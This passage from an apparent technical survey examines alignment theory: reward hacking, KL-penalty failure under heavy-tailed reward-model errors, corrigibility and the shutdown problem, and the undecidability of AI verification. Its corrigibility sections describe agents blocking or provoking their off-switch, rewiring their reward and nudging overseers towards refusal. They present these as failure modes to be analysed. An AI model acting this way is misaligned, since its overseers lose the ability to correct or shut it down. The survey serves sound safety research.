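The reward used in training is usually a proxy for the true reward, whatever its source. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy value never lowers the true reward.

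Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Each point gained on the proxy means one more of those two rooms is clean, and the robot can neglect at most the kitchen in exchange, so the true value cannot fall. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

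The first proxy also fails when the robot can act randomly. If the robot switches from cleaning the kitchen every day to cleaning only the attic, and only on one day in ten, chosen at random, the proxy rises from 0 to 0.1 while the true value falls from 1 to 0.1.

The same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward multiplied by the (discounted) number of times the policy visits that pair, so value is linear in these visit counts. Unless two linear functions rank everything alike or one of them is constant, there is a direction in which one rises and the other falls. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, the system can move in that direction, raising the proxy while lowering the true reward. So over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if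 it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. The same holds for the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones, because each still contains every small variation on some policy.

When the set of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. To construct the proxy, they gradually change the true reward towards one that reverses the ranking of some policies, and stop when two policies first tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

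The theorem has limited practical use because it shows that some suitable proxy exists, but not that a developer's own proxy is suitable. Neural networks on digital computers can technically represent only finitely many policies, but there are so many that the first tie probably occurs almost immediately, when the proxy is still nearly identical to the true reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar theorem about a system's model of how the world responds to its actions. With a large enough set of policies, an imperfect model essentially always ranks some pair of them in the wrong order, even if the reward is perfect. Restricting the system to a finite set of policies does not prevent this in general, although planning only a limited distance ahead avoids a relaxed version of the problem.

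These theorems concern what could go wrong, and Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts even a dishwashing robot's failure to solve climate change, if some policy would have solved it while leaving the dishes dirty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this definition is too restrictive, and that a better one would separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and set a threshold for acceptable true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets a much weaker requirement. It uses human feedback to correct the proxy until the proxy is unhackable for two policies, the one that training produced and a reference policy. People can realistically check that, although further training would produce a new policy to check. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated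 Proxies* (2026) trains against every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward, which protects against errors within that set.

### How far to push an imperfect reward

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. A penalty, usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, keeps the new policy P close to the original model Q. The KL divergence is the average of ln(P/Q) over the new policy's outputs.

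Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose an error above t has probability 1/t³ under the original policy, so that an error above a million has probability 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy that raises this probability to 10⁻⁵ increases the average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 0.0003. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

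The new policy behaves almost exactly like the original except for very rare outputs with extremely high scores. If true quality has light tails, average true quality hardly changes. "Catastrophic" in the title therefore means that training brings no real improvement, which would be harmless if the original model was safe. But if the harm from bad outputs is heavy-tailed, the theorem applies to harm as well, and a policy that diverges only slightly from a safe model can have much higher expected harm.

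Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without limit if true quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, on tens of thousands of random or generated texts and found mostly light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. If a model produced the highest-reward text they found 1% of the time, KL divergence would rise by 13.35 and the average reward by less than 0.03.

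Independence is the weaker assumption. If errors occur only in answers of ordinary quality but vary twice as much as quality does, selecting for extremely high scores finds ordinary answers with large errors instead of excellent answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this kind between error and quality explains why other researchers saw true quality fall as training on a proxy continued.

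Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain if a highly capable system is to maximise it safely. In a simplified version of their theorem, a share s of all possible outcomes is safe, and each outcome has a probability a of being within the system's reach. The designer must specify the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes are reachable. For the system to end up with a safe outcome at least half the time, the proxy needs at least

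(1/a) × [½ log₂(½/s) + ½ log₂(½/(1 − s))]

bits of information. The bracket is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, and 1/a is the number of alternatives needed in case the first ones are out of reach.

For s = 0.001 and a = one in a million, this is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which annotators could supply. Marklund and colleagues estimate far more for an AI that maintains a company's software, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, because they treat each outcome as a complete record of future events. Nobody has measured s or a for a real system, so the theorem can't be used to determine which figure is more realistic. The theorem also assumes that the designer can learn nothing about one outcome's value from another's, much like Wolpert's uniform average. An extension allows perfect generalisation within clusters of similar outcomes but none between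 them.

The same paper offers two remedies. One is to limit how hard the system optimises. Under mild conditions, some proxies with arbitrarily little information still improve on uninformed behaviour if the system pursues them gently enough. The other is to let the system keep learning people's preferences during use, when it can ask about the outcomes within its reach.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) derives a related result from five axioms, including limited resources and an evaluation that covers only some aspects of quality. An optimised system puts too little effort into the aspects that the evaluation leaves out, much as pupils neglect a subject that isn't in the exam. The paper argues that the problem grows as systems gain more tools, because combinations of tools multiply faster than anyone can test them. Neglect is not always harmful, so a safety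 evaluation has to cover only the aspects where neglect could hurt someone, provided its designers know which those are.

### Preferences that behaviour leaves open

Even when behaviour alone does not determine a reward, a system may be able to learn it from behaviour combined with normative assumptions. People often agree when they infer each other's preferences, which Armstrong and Mindermann explain by shared normative assumptions. A developer can give a system similar assumptions, for instance by having it treat what people say as evidence of what they want. If Ann says that she likes tea, that counts against the second explanation, unless she also says the opposite of what she means. The assumption that people mostly mean what they say rules this out, but a system that starts with no assumptions could not learn it from any amount of listening to Ann.

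Developers using RLHF make an assumption of this kind when they treat comparisons between answers as evidence of quality. However, *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that for any pretrained model and training method, there is some goal for which even error-free comparisons produce a model well short of the best achievable. Suppose a model must answer two equally common kinds of question in the same style. Short answers are slightly better for one kind, and long answers prevent serious accidents for the other. Error-free comparisons split evenly between short and long answers and don't show which difference matters more. Inconsistent choices can reveal the strength of a preference, as Ann's occasional coffees did, but only if developers know how inconsistency depends on strength.

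A system may not need to know the whole reward. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm produced valid text without identifying the language, and in the lift example either reward leads to the right button as long as nobody changes the wiring. Ambiguity is dangerous when the remaining rewards differ on which actions are harmful, as a reward and its opposite always do unless both are constant. A universal criterion learned from people would need an assumption that resolves these differences correctly on every task. The assumption that people choose what they like is probably good enough for breakfast drinks, but much less so for cigarettes.

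## The cost of many objectives, and corrigibility as a smaller target

Developers usually want a system to satisfy several preferences from several people at once. An assistant should be helpful, honest and discreet, and its raters, engineers and customers may judge each of these differently. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree. If that amount grows too fast with the number of objectives, a criterion covering all human values would be impractical even if a system could learn each value separately.

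### Agreement between agents with different beliefs

The framework has M objectives and N agents, who may be people or AI systems. Each objective gives a value between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of a task. Each agent starts with its own prior (its initial probabilities for the states) and some private information about which state is real. The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two agents' expected values for that objective differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

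An early version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), illustrates this with a human, Alice, and a robot, Rob. Alice tells Rob her current estimate. Rob knows what she would have said in each state, so he rules out the states that don't match and replies with his updated estimate. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents with the same prior need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 2,000, up to a constant factor. Nayebi drops the assumption of a shared prior because people and AI systems will not start with the same beliefs on every task.

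Nayebi claims that the agents still reach agreement, after on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. The proof assumes that disagreement always leads to a surprising message. This is true for agents with a common prior but not in general, so the claim needs a further assumption. For example, suppose Alice assigns a 90% probability to a floor being wet, Rob assigns 10%, and neither has any private information. Their messages rule out no states, so they stay at 90% and 10% forever.

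### Whether 660,000 bits is too many

Nayebi's main lower bound doesn't depend on D. For some objectives, states and priors, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. The logarithm is there because Alice needs log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits to tell Rob which of 100 levels an objective has. A thousand unrelated objectives take a thousand times as many bits, and N² grows roughly with the number of pairs of agents.

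For M = 1,000, N = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 660,000 bits, up to a constant. That is roughly 14,000 words of plain text, which ten people could exchange in a few days. If the AI systems only have to agree with the people, not with each other, Nayebi suggests replacing N² with N, which gives about 66,000 bits.

So the formula alone does not imply intractability. Nayebi's bound becomes exponential when M grows as large as D, with a separate objective for every state of the world. A task described by 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states, and nobody could discuss that many objectives. But people rarely hold a separate value for each state. One objective, such as "don't injure anyone", covers a huge number of states, and related objectives share information, which the worst case rules out. The theorem shows that some sets of objectives are intractable, but whether human values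 are one of them is an empirical question.

For "smooth" protocols, which don't drive the agents' beliefs much further apart, a version of the bound replaces log(1/ε) with ν + log(1/ε), where ν measures how far apart the priors are. This makes little difference, since ν is at most 1 in this theorem.

Nayebi summarised this work in a forum post, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*. A commenter suggested that pretraining, in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, may already supply most of the information that alignment requires. Human values could be complicated and still be almost entirely deducible from that text, so developers would only need to supply a pointer to them. Nayebi replied that building the pointer means resolving the same ambiguity, and that the bound applies at whatever stage the bits are supplied. The commenter accepted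 this but noted that 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) hold about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

Both points are correct, and together they make the general bound matter less in practice, because 10¹⁵ bits is more than a billion times 660,000. The harder question is whether the text contains the right bits. Picking one candidate from a million takes only 20 bits, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we cannot tell from behaviour alone which candidate describes what people want.

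### Large state spaces and rare dangers

A stronger bound, of order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), does depend on D. It applies to agents that first construct a common prior by a particular method, using messages in which each bit shifts probabilities by a limited factor. With 20 yes-or-no features, D is about a million. For ν = ½ and the same M, N and ε as before, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.5 gigabytes. With 100 features, it is over 10³⁴ bits, which is intractable. Agents can avoid sending this many bits if they can group states, as in the temperature rules, where one or two numbers describe infinitely many temperatures.

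Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power, which estimate one another's beliefs by random sampling. In one construction, two priors differ by ν because of a single rare state, and the agents must draw at least on the order of 1/ν samples before their first message. If ν shrinks like e⁻ᴰ, where D is the number of states, even 100 states can require about 10⁴³ samples. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" because finite sampling misses rare, high-loss states.

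This conclusion is too strong. When two priors differ by only 10⁻⁴³, the expected values they give to an objective between 0 and 1 differ by no more than that, so the agents start out almost in agreement. The rare state matters only if its harm is so large that people need agreement to about 43 decimal places. The construction also covers just one family of protocols. As with the earlier theorems on proxies, the possibility of reward hacking does not make it certain.

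Nayebi also calculates that, for two agents that imitate perfect reasoners, the number of steps would be a number with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for a particular protocol, so it doesn't show that agents need anywhere near that many steps.

Nayebi's practical advice, which is more persuasive than the word "inevitable", is that developers should concentrate testing on the states where mistakes are most dangerous and keep the list of objectives short. Concentrating the tests again requires knowing which states are dangerous. Keeping the list short suggests looking for a small criterion. Such a criterion may be enough, just as a railway signal can fail safely without passengers agreeing on how to trade punctuality against comfort.

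### Combining the rankings of many people

Nayebi's agents share their objectives and differ only in their beliefs. People also want different things, and more communication need not change that. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete group ranking while meeting three conditions:

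- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting can fail to identify a best option. Suppose three supervisors rank what a robot should do when a sensor fails. From best to worst, the first ranks the options stop, slow down, carry on; the second ranks them slow down, carry on, stop; and the third ranks them carry on, stop, slow down. By two votes to one, stopping beats slowing down, slowing down beats carrying on, and carrying on beats stopping, so every option loses to another.

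Peter Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, used related theorems, mostly about comparing populations of different sizes, to argue against giving AI systems an exact objective function for high-stakes decisions about people. Eckersley suggested that a system could instead use a partial ordering, which leaves some options unranked, or assign probabilities to several complete orderings. The impossibility results then become statements about how much uncertainty the system must keep.

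A partial ordering based on unanimity would not rank any of the robot's three options above another. But all three supervisors would probably rank each option above dropping the load on someone. A safety criterion may need only comparisons like these, so Arrow's theorem does not rule it out.

### Making a system that accepts correction

People who disagree about almost everything else may still want an AI system to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown by authorised people. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, a forum post, explains that corrigibility is attractive because it seems simpler to describe than everything people value and lets developers fix goals they got wrong. The post also explains that corrigibility is difficult because a rational agent normally has a reason to protect its current goals, since it will achieve less of what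 it now wants if someone changes them.

Nate Soares and colleagues gave the idea a formal shape in 2015, in a paper titled *Corrigibility*. They asked for an agent that

- shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button,
- does not try to prevent the press,
- does not try to cause the press,
- creates other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and
- otherwise pursues its normal goal.

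The second and third requirements conflict. If finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent and an ordered shutdown is worth 0, the agent gains by blocking the button. If its designers raise the value of an ordered shutdown to 20, it gains by getting someone to press the button. They can make the two values equal, an approach called utility indifference, but then the agent has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into its successors. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, a set of talk slides (Nayebi, 2025), describes another flaw. The agent can arrange for the button to be pressed whenever things go badly, so that an unpressed button becomes a sign that things are going well. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all five requirements.

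Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves three theorems showing that agents which satisfy some reasonable-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent their shutdown button being pressed, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so. More patient agents will make larger sacrifices.

An agent might have to choose between shutting down today with five coins and shutting down tomorrow with five coins. If it prefers one, it has a reason to influence the shutdown button. If it is exactly indifferent, adding one coin to either option gives it a reason. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, so that an extra coin doesn't create one. This uses the same device as Eckersley's partial orderings. The theorems show that designers who want both competence and corrigibility must give up at least one of the conditions the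 theorems assume. They don't show that trained systems satisfy those conditions.

### Five utilities in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) begins with another impossibility result. It covers environments where the agent gets no reward after shutdown and can rewire its reward to more than twice anything it could otherwise get. An agent that maximises a single reward will rewire it if it can, and will resist shutdown if continuing is worth more than zero. Both results depend on how these environments assign rewards. They don't rule out a single reward function that favours deferring, and Nayebi's own solution combines five utilities into one weighted sum.

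The solution is set in a one-round game. The assistant can act at once (which disables the off-switch), propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person either approves the action or switches the assistant off. The assistant can also send the person messages. Its utilities, in order of priority, are:

1. Deference, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
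2. Keeping the off-switch, which penalises any change in the chance that the switch works.
3. Truthfulness, which is +1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, a penalty between 0 and 1 for changing a chosen set of other measures, compared with doing nothing.
5. Task reward, which lies between −B and B.

Suppose B = 1, the smallest non-zero impact penalty is 0.5, and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. If the assistant waits, its worst possible score is 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, which it gets if it lies, has the maximum impact and does the task as badly as possible. If it acts without approval, its best possible score is −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. Waiting therefore scores higher whatever the assistant believes and however the person behaves. A similar comparison shows that telling the truth always scores higher than lying.

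The argument for low impact has a gap because it assumes that some truthful message always leads to zero impact. If carrying out the approved task changes any of the chosen measures, approval brings a penalty that the weights make larger than any possible gain from the task. The assistant then scores best when the person refuses, so it has a reason to choose true statements that make refusal likely. This violates the requirement not to cause shutdown. Designers can avoid the problem only by choosing measures that ordinary work does not change, and these will differ from task to task.

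Another recent design, besides Nayebi's, appears in *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper. It presents a way to construct a corrigible version of nearly any goal without losing performance. The method uses predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent an update without penalty. Crediting the agent with that amount when it accepts the update removes its reason to resist.

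### How failure grows with error

A real assistant would have to learn these utilities and would plan imperfectly. Nayebi defines a failure as acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or having any impact on the chosen measures. In one round, its probability is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × learning error),

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. In the example C is 3.2, so a planning error of 0.0001 and a learning error of 0.00005 keep the chance of failure below 0.1%.

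The bound is useful only if the learning error is small for every possible history of the game, because the theorem uses the largest error over all of them. The abstract instead describes a mean-squared error, which is an average. As with the earlier learning guarantees, training data alone can support only the claim about the average.

Another theorem covers T rounds and any new agents the assistant creates, provided they inherit its utilities. Each round counts γ times as much as the one before. The bound on the chance of failure is still proportional to the errors, but it also contains the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … with T terms, which grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For γ = 0.05 and ten rounds, the sum is about 5 × 10¹¹.

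Values of γ closer to 1 would make the sum smaller, but the proof does not cover them because the gaps between weights must outweigh everything that later rounds could be worth. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 at best, and suggests capping rewards otherwise. In fact, no weights meet all the conditions unless γ is below 1/11, because raising one weight means raising every weight above it. Agents that plan far ahead often use values such as 0.99. When γ is 1/2 or more, the proof fails even with capped rewards, because the cap limits the gaps as well as the later rewards.

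The theorem's other conclusions are weak too. Nayebi represents gradual loss of control with a meter from 0 to 1. If no failure occurs, the chance that the meter ever exceeds λ over T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.9 and ten rounds, that bound is 96%. The guarantee that people benefit overall applies only if the worst expected task reward equals the best possible one, and even then it allows no error.

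These are weaknesses of the proof, and an assistant built this way might behave much better than the bounds require. If the assistant treated each round separately, the one-round theorem would apply to each one, and the bound would grow only in proportion to the number of rounds.

Paul Christiano offered a different argument for tolerating errors. He suggested that corrigibility has a "basin of attraction", in which a nearly corrigible agent would help its overseers build a more corrigible one, so small errors would shrink over time. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that this is an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, understand its faults and fix them. Nayebi's theorems do not settle the dispute, because they limit the damage from small errors without showing that the errors shrink.

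### Whether the first goal crowds out the rest

A commenter on Nayebi's post objected that strict priority may make the lower goals irrelevant. Suppose one plan keeps the off-switch working with probability 0.999990 and another with probability 0.999991. An agent that strictly prioritizes the off-switch takes the second plan, even if the first plan would cure a disease. Such estimates are almost never exactly equal, so the agent would almost never consider its second goal. The commenter concluded that strict priority needs an agent that looks only a short way ahead and is certain about the things its higher goals depend on.

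Nayebi replied that the four safety utilities each test a single step. The assistant satisfies the first by waiting, without predicting anything, and the low-impact test compares one step with doing nothing. Only the task reward involves long-term planning, and it comes last. The commenter agreed that the formal model works this way, and said the challenge is to get an actual AI to be this short-sighted about its safety goals.

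The reply is convincing for deference, since an assistant can detect whether it is waiting. It is less convincing for low impact, which depends on predictions and can take very small values. In the 2026 workshop version of the paper, Nayebi suggests rounding the penalty up to fixed steps. With steps of 0.01, the low-impact weight must be more than 200 times the task weight, and an impact of 0.0001 receives the same penalty as one of 0.01. Another suggestion is to ignore impacts below a threshold, but someone would have to choose that threshold.

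The many-round theorem also fits the reply badly, because it describes an agent that maximises a sum over future rounds. If such an agent earns a point each time it waits and nothing after shutdown, it has a reason to stay switched on.

### Overseers who are wrong, slow or absent

Nayebi proves with a short example that corrigibility alone does not make a system harmless. An action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The assistant breaks none of the rules when it waits, tells the truth and then takes the action, even though shutting down would be less harmful.

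Nayebi adds two assumptions from work by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt to guarantee a benefit. Under "vigilance", the overseer switches the assistant off whenever that seems better given the available information. Under "caution", switching off has an expected value of at least zero. The expected result then cannot be negative, because the overseer picks the better of two options and switching off is always one of them. The system's fail-safe behaviour therefore depends mostly on the overseer and the task. The guarantee also covers only the average result, so a vigilant overseer who cannot see a person behind the robot may still approve an action that injures that person.

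Real overseers are not always vigilant. If an assistant makes 1,000 requests a day, 1% of them are harmful and the overseer misses 5% of those, it carries out a harmful action every two days on average. Overseers may also have bad intentions. Wilbin describes a proposal by the researcher Max Harms for an AI that defers entirely to its operators and has no values of its own. Harms proposes this because any other values could become distorted as the AI improves itself. Such an AI would have no objection to a harmful order.

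The model assumes that the person in the game always answers before anything else happens, so it doesn't cover slow overseers. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in the two seconds its overseer takes to reply. Nayebi acknowledges in the slides that constant waiting is inconvenient for users, and suggests training a classifier to recognise actions that need no approval. That would reduce the waiting, but the classifier would have to judge correctly which actions are harmless, and the criterion was supposed to avoid much of that judgement.

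The valve problem returns when the overseer is absent. Even a perfectly corrigible control box must leave its valve open or shut when it loses contact, and corrigibility does not determine which. Where stopping is harmless and an attentive person is always available, a single rule of waiting for approval could cover a great many tasks. For each of the other tasks, designers have to choose a safe default.

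## Whether a system can be checked against the criterion

A developer who has chosen a criterion, such as "always wait for approval", must still check whether a particular system meets it. Tests on sample situations can only show that failures are rare. A guarantee for every input requires examining the program itself, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that there is no general method for answering some questions about programs. Several recent papers conclude that nobody can verify the safety of an advanced AI system.

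### A program that does harm only if another program halts

The halting problem is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it. Suppose some program H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then use H to write a program C that takes the text of any program as input. C uses H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text, then does the opposite, looping for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". When C is given its own text, it stops exactly when H predicts that it won't. H is therefore wrong about C, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

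To see what this means for safety, take any program P with an input x, and consider a control program with two steps:

1. Run P on x.
2. Open the gas valve.

Suppose a program runs P, which has no connection to the valve, and opens the valve only when P halts. A checker that could decide, for every program, whether it ever opens the valve would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. Even a single case can be hard. If P goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes, deciding whether the valve ever opens would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

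If the valve is ever going to open, running the program in a simulator will eventually show it. But a valve that has stayed shut for a year of simulated time may still open later.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that runs for ever without doing anything lacks the property, and some program G has it. Then the program "run P on x, then behave like G" has the property exactly when P halts on x. If the program that runs for ever has the property, the same argument works with a G that lacks it. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length or whether it contains a command to open a valve.

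*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) uses a two-step program of this kind to argue that people cannot contain an AI far more intelligent than any human. It defines containment as stopping the system from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and letting it act otherwise. This requires deciding whether an arbitrary program will do harm, which is undecidable.

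### One chosen program instead of all programs

The main reply came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas developers need to know about the particular program they intend to run. Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and engineers have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system.

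The theorem also allows a checker that never passes an unsafe program but sometimes rejects safe ones. If only one command can open the valve, a checker that rejects every program containing that command will never pass a program that opens it. It will also wrongly reject the two-step program when P runs for ever, but that mistake is harmless. Containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it forbids such mistakes, because the system must be free to act whenever doing so is harmless. Their theorem therefore does not rule out the kind of checking that a fail-safe criterion needs, although a checker that rejects too much would be useless.

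Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They assume that a superintelligent system must be able to run any program and that it takes the state of the world as input. Its behaviour could then be as unpredictable as an arbitrary program's, even if its own code never changes. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think a system restricted in this way could not solve problems like epidemics and poverty. CSER answers that designers could build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

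A system that can run arbitrary programs may still be unable to take arbitrary actions. An interpreter with no command for opening a valve cannot open it, whatever it computes. Limiting the commands helps less with a chatbot, because harmful and harmless advice are both text. CSER also concedes that a system that is predictable in principle may be too complicated for anyone to predict in practice.

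One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows how much people can settle case by case. A busy beaver is a simple machine that runs the longest or writes the most symbols before halting, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No procedure can identify the busy beavers for every number of states. The 2016 paper reported a five-state record of 47,176,870 steps and about 40 machines that nobody had proved to run for ever. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the record was the maximum. A developer likewise has to check only one system at a time.

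### Systems built to halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems only from components that provably have the desired property, joined by operations that preserve it. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers always halts. If its input has L bits, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs, which makes verification decidable but impractically slow for all but very short inputs.

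An easier alternative is to filter the outputs. A "judge" program checks each output before release and replaces any it rejects with a fallback it accepts. For instance, if a network's output is supposed to be a probability, a final step can turn anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The result is then always in the right range, even if nobody understands the network.

The filter guarantees only what the judge tests. It also needs an acceptable fallback for every input, and the control box had none when it could not distinguish a gas line from a cooling line. Judging can be hard too. Großmann describes a 2026 result by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. They also found settings in which filtering the outputs is computationally intractable.

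A language model with a cap on the length of its answer always halts, but an agent that calls the model in a loop until it has finished a task may not. Melo and colleagues would add a global step counter or a mechanism that eventually forces the model into a final state. They also suggest a reward that falls over time, which they say guarantees halting. That reward only gives the system a reason to stop, unlike a counter, which stops it whatever its goals are.

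Requiring the whole system to halt is stricter than necessary, and would be dangerous in a ventilator. A controller can safely run indefinitely if each step finishes in time and leaves the system in a safe state. If the ventilator's pressure is safe at the start, and every step that begins at a safe pressure also ends at one, the pressure stays safe. Engineers often use this kind of proof for systems that have to keep running.

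Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable problem can still be intractable. They suggest keeping the number of steps or states to something like 2⁸⁰, rather than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states of a computer with a million bits of memory. A machine that checked a billion states a second would still need about 38 million years to check 2⁸⁰ states. A practical proof therefore has to use the system's structure to cover many states at once, as the ventilator argument does.

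### Audits over a short horizon

Nayebi applies the halting argument to corrigibility. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules of corrigibility, because a hacker could turn the agent into a program that misbehaves only if another program halts. Nayebi says that even an overseer that could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs could not decide this. This conclusion assumes that the agent has the same power. Such an overseer could decide the question for ordinary agents.

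The problem becomes decidable when the checker looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the agent and its environment are both deterministic, the checker can simulate those steps. For the general case, Nayebi claims that a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the chance of misbehaviour within those steps is exactly zero. The audit would reveal only "safe" or "unsafe", so a company could keep its model's parameters secret.

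The claim is almost certainly too strong. Suppose an agent sets 100 on-off switches at random and misbehaves only if the settings meet every requirement on a list, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". Its chance of misbehaving is zero exactly when no settings meet them all, so Nayebi's algorithm could quickly determine whether any such list can be met. This is a version of the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Few computer scientists think that is possible.

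A developer rarely needs the chance of misbehaviour to be exactly zero. If the puzzle has one solution, the agent misbehaves about once in 10³⁰ runs. The earlier test of 3,000 error-free trials is enough to show that misbehaviour is rare, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who knows the solution and can set the switches.

Nayebi recommends repeating short audits instead of trying to certify safety for ever. This works only if each audit also checks that the system can still reach safety at the end of the audited period. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second. If the car is 70 metres from a wall, a two-second audit would pass it because it travels only 60 metres in that time, although it can no longer avoid the crash. With the added check, a series of short audits can protect a system that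 runs indefinitely, provided that each audit finishes before the system acts and the simulated road matches the real one.

### Why finite networks are hard to check

Most neural networks are not general-purpose programs, so Rice's theorem does not apply to them directly. Checking them can still take too long. Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete.

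The switch puzzle shows why. Each switch becomes a number between 0 (off) and 1 (on), and the network adds up two kinds of penalty:

- For the requirement "a is on, b is off or c is on", a neuron computes ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c). If every switch is fully on or fully off, this is 1 when the requirement fails and 0 when it holds.
- For each switch a, the network adds a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between.

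No penalty is negative, so the total is 0 exactly when every switch is fully on or off and every requirement holds. The network therefore violates the safety criterion "the output always stays above 0" if and only if the puzzle has a solution, and a fast checker for ReLU networks would also solve these puzzles quickly. In the other direction, a single bad input proves a violation, and anyone can confirm it by running the network. The question of whether a violation exists is therefore in NP, which makes it no harder than the puzzle.

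Checking a network is hard because each neuron can be either off (output 0) or on, so a network with 1,000 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. For any one combination, the network's output is a linear function of its input, which standard methods can check quickly. Over a narrow range of inputs, most neurons may never switch. If only 20 can, about a million combinations remain, which a computer can handle. This is one reason practical tools can verify some networks despite the worst-case result.

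### Transformers and inputs too long to exist

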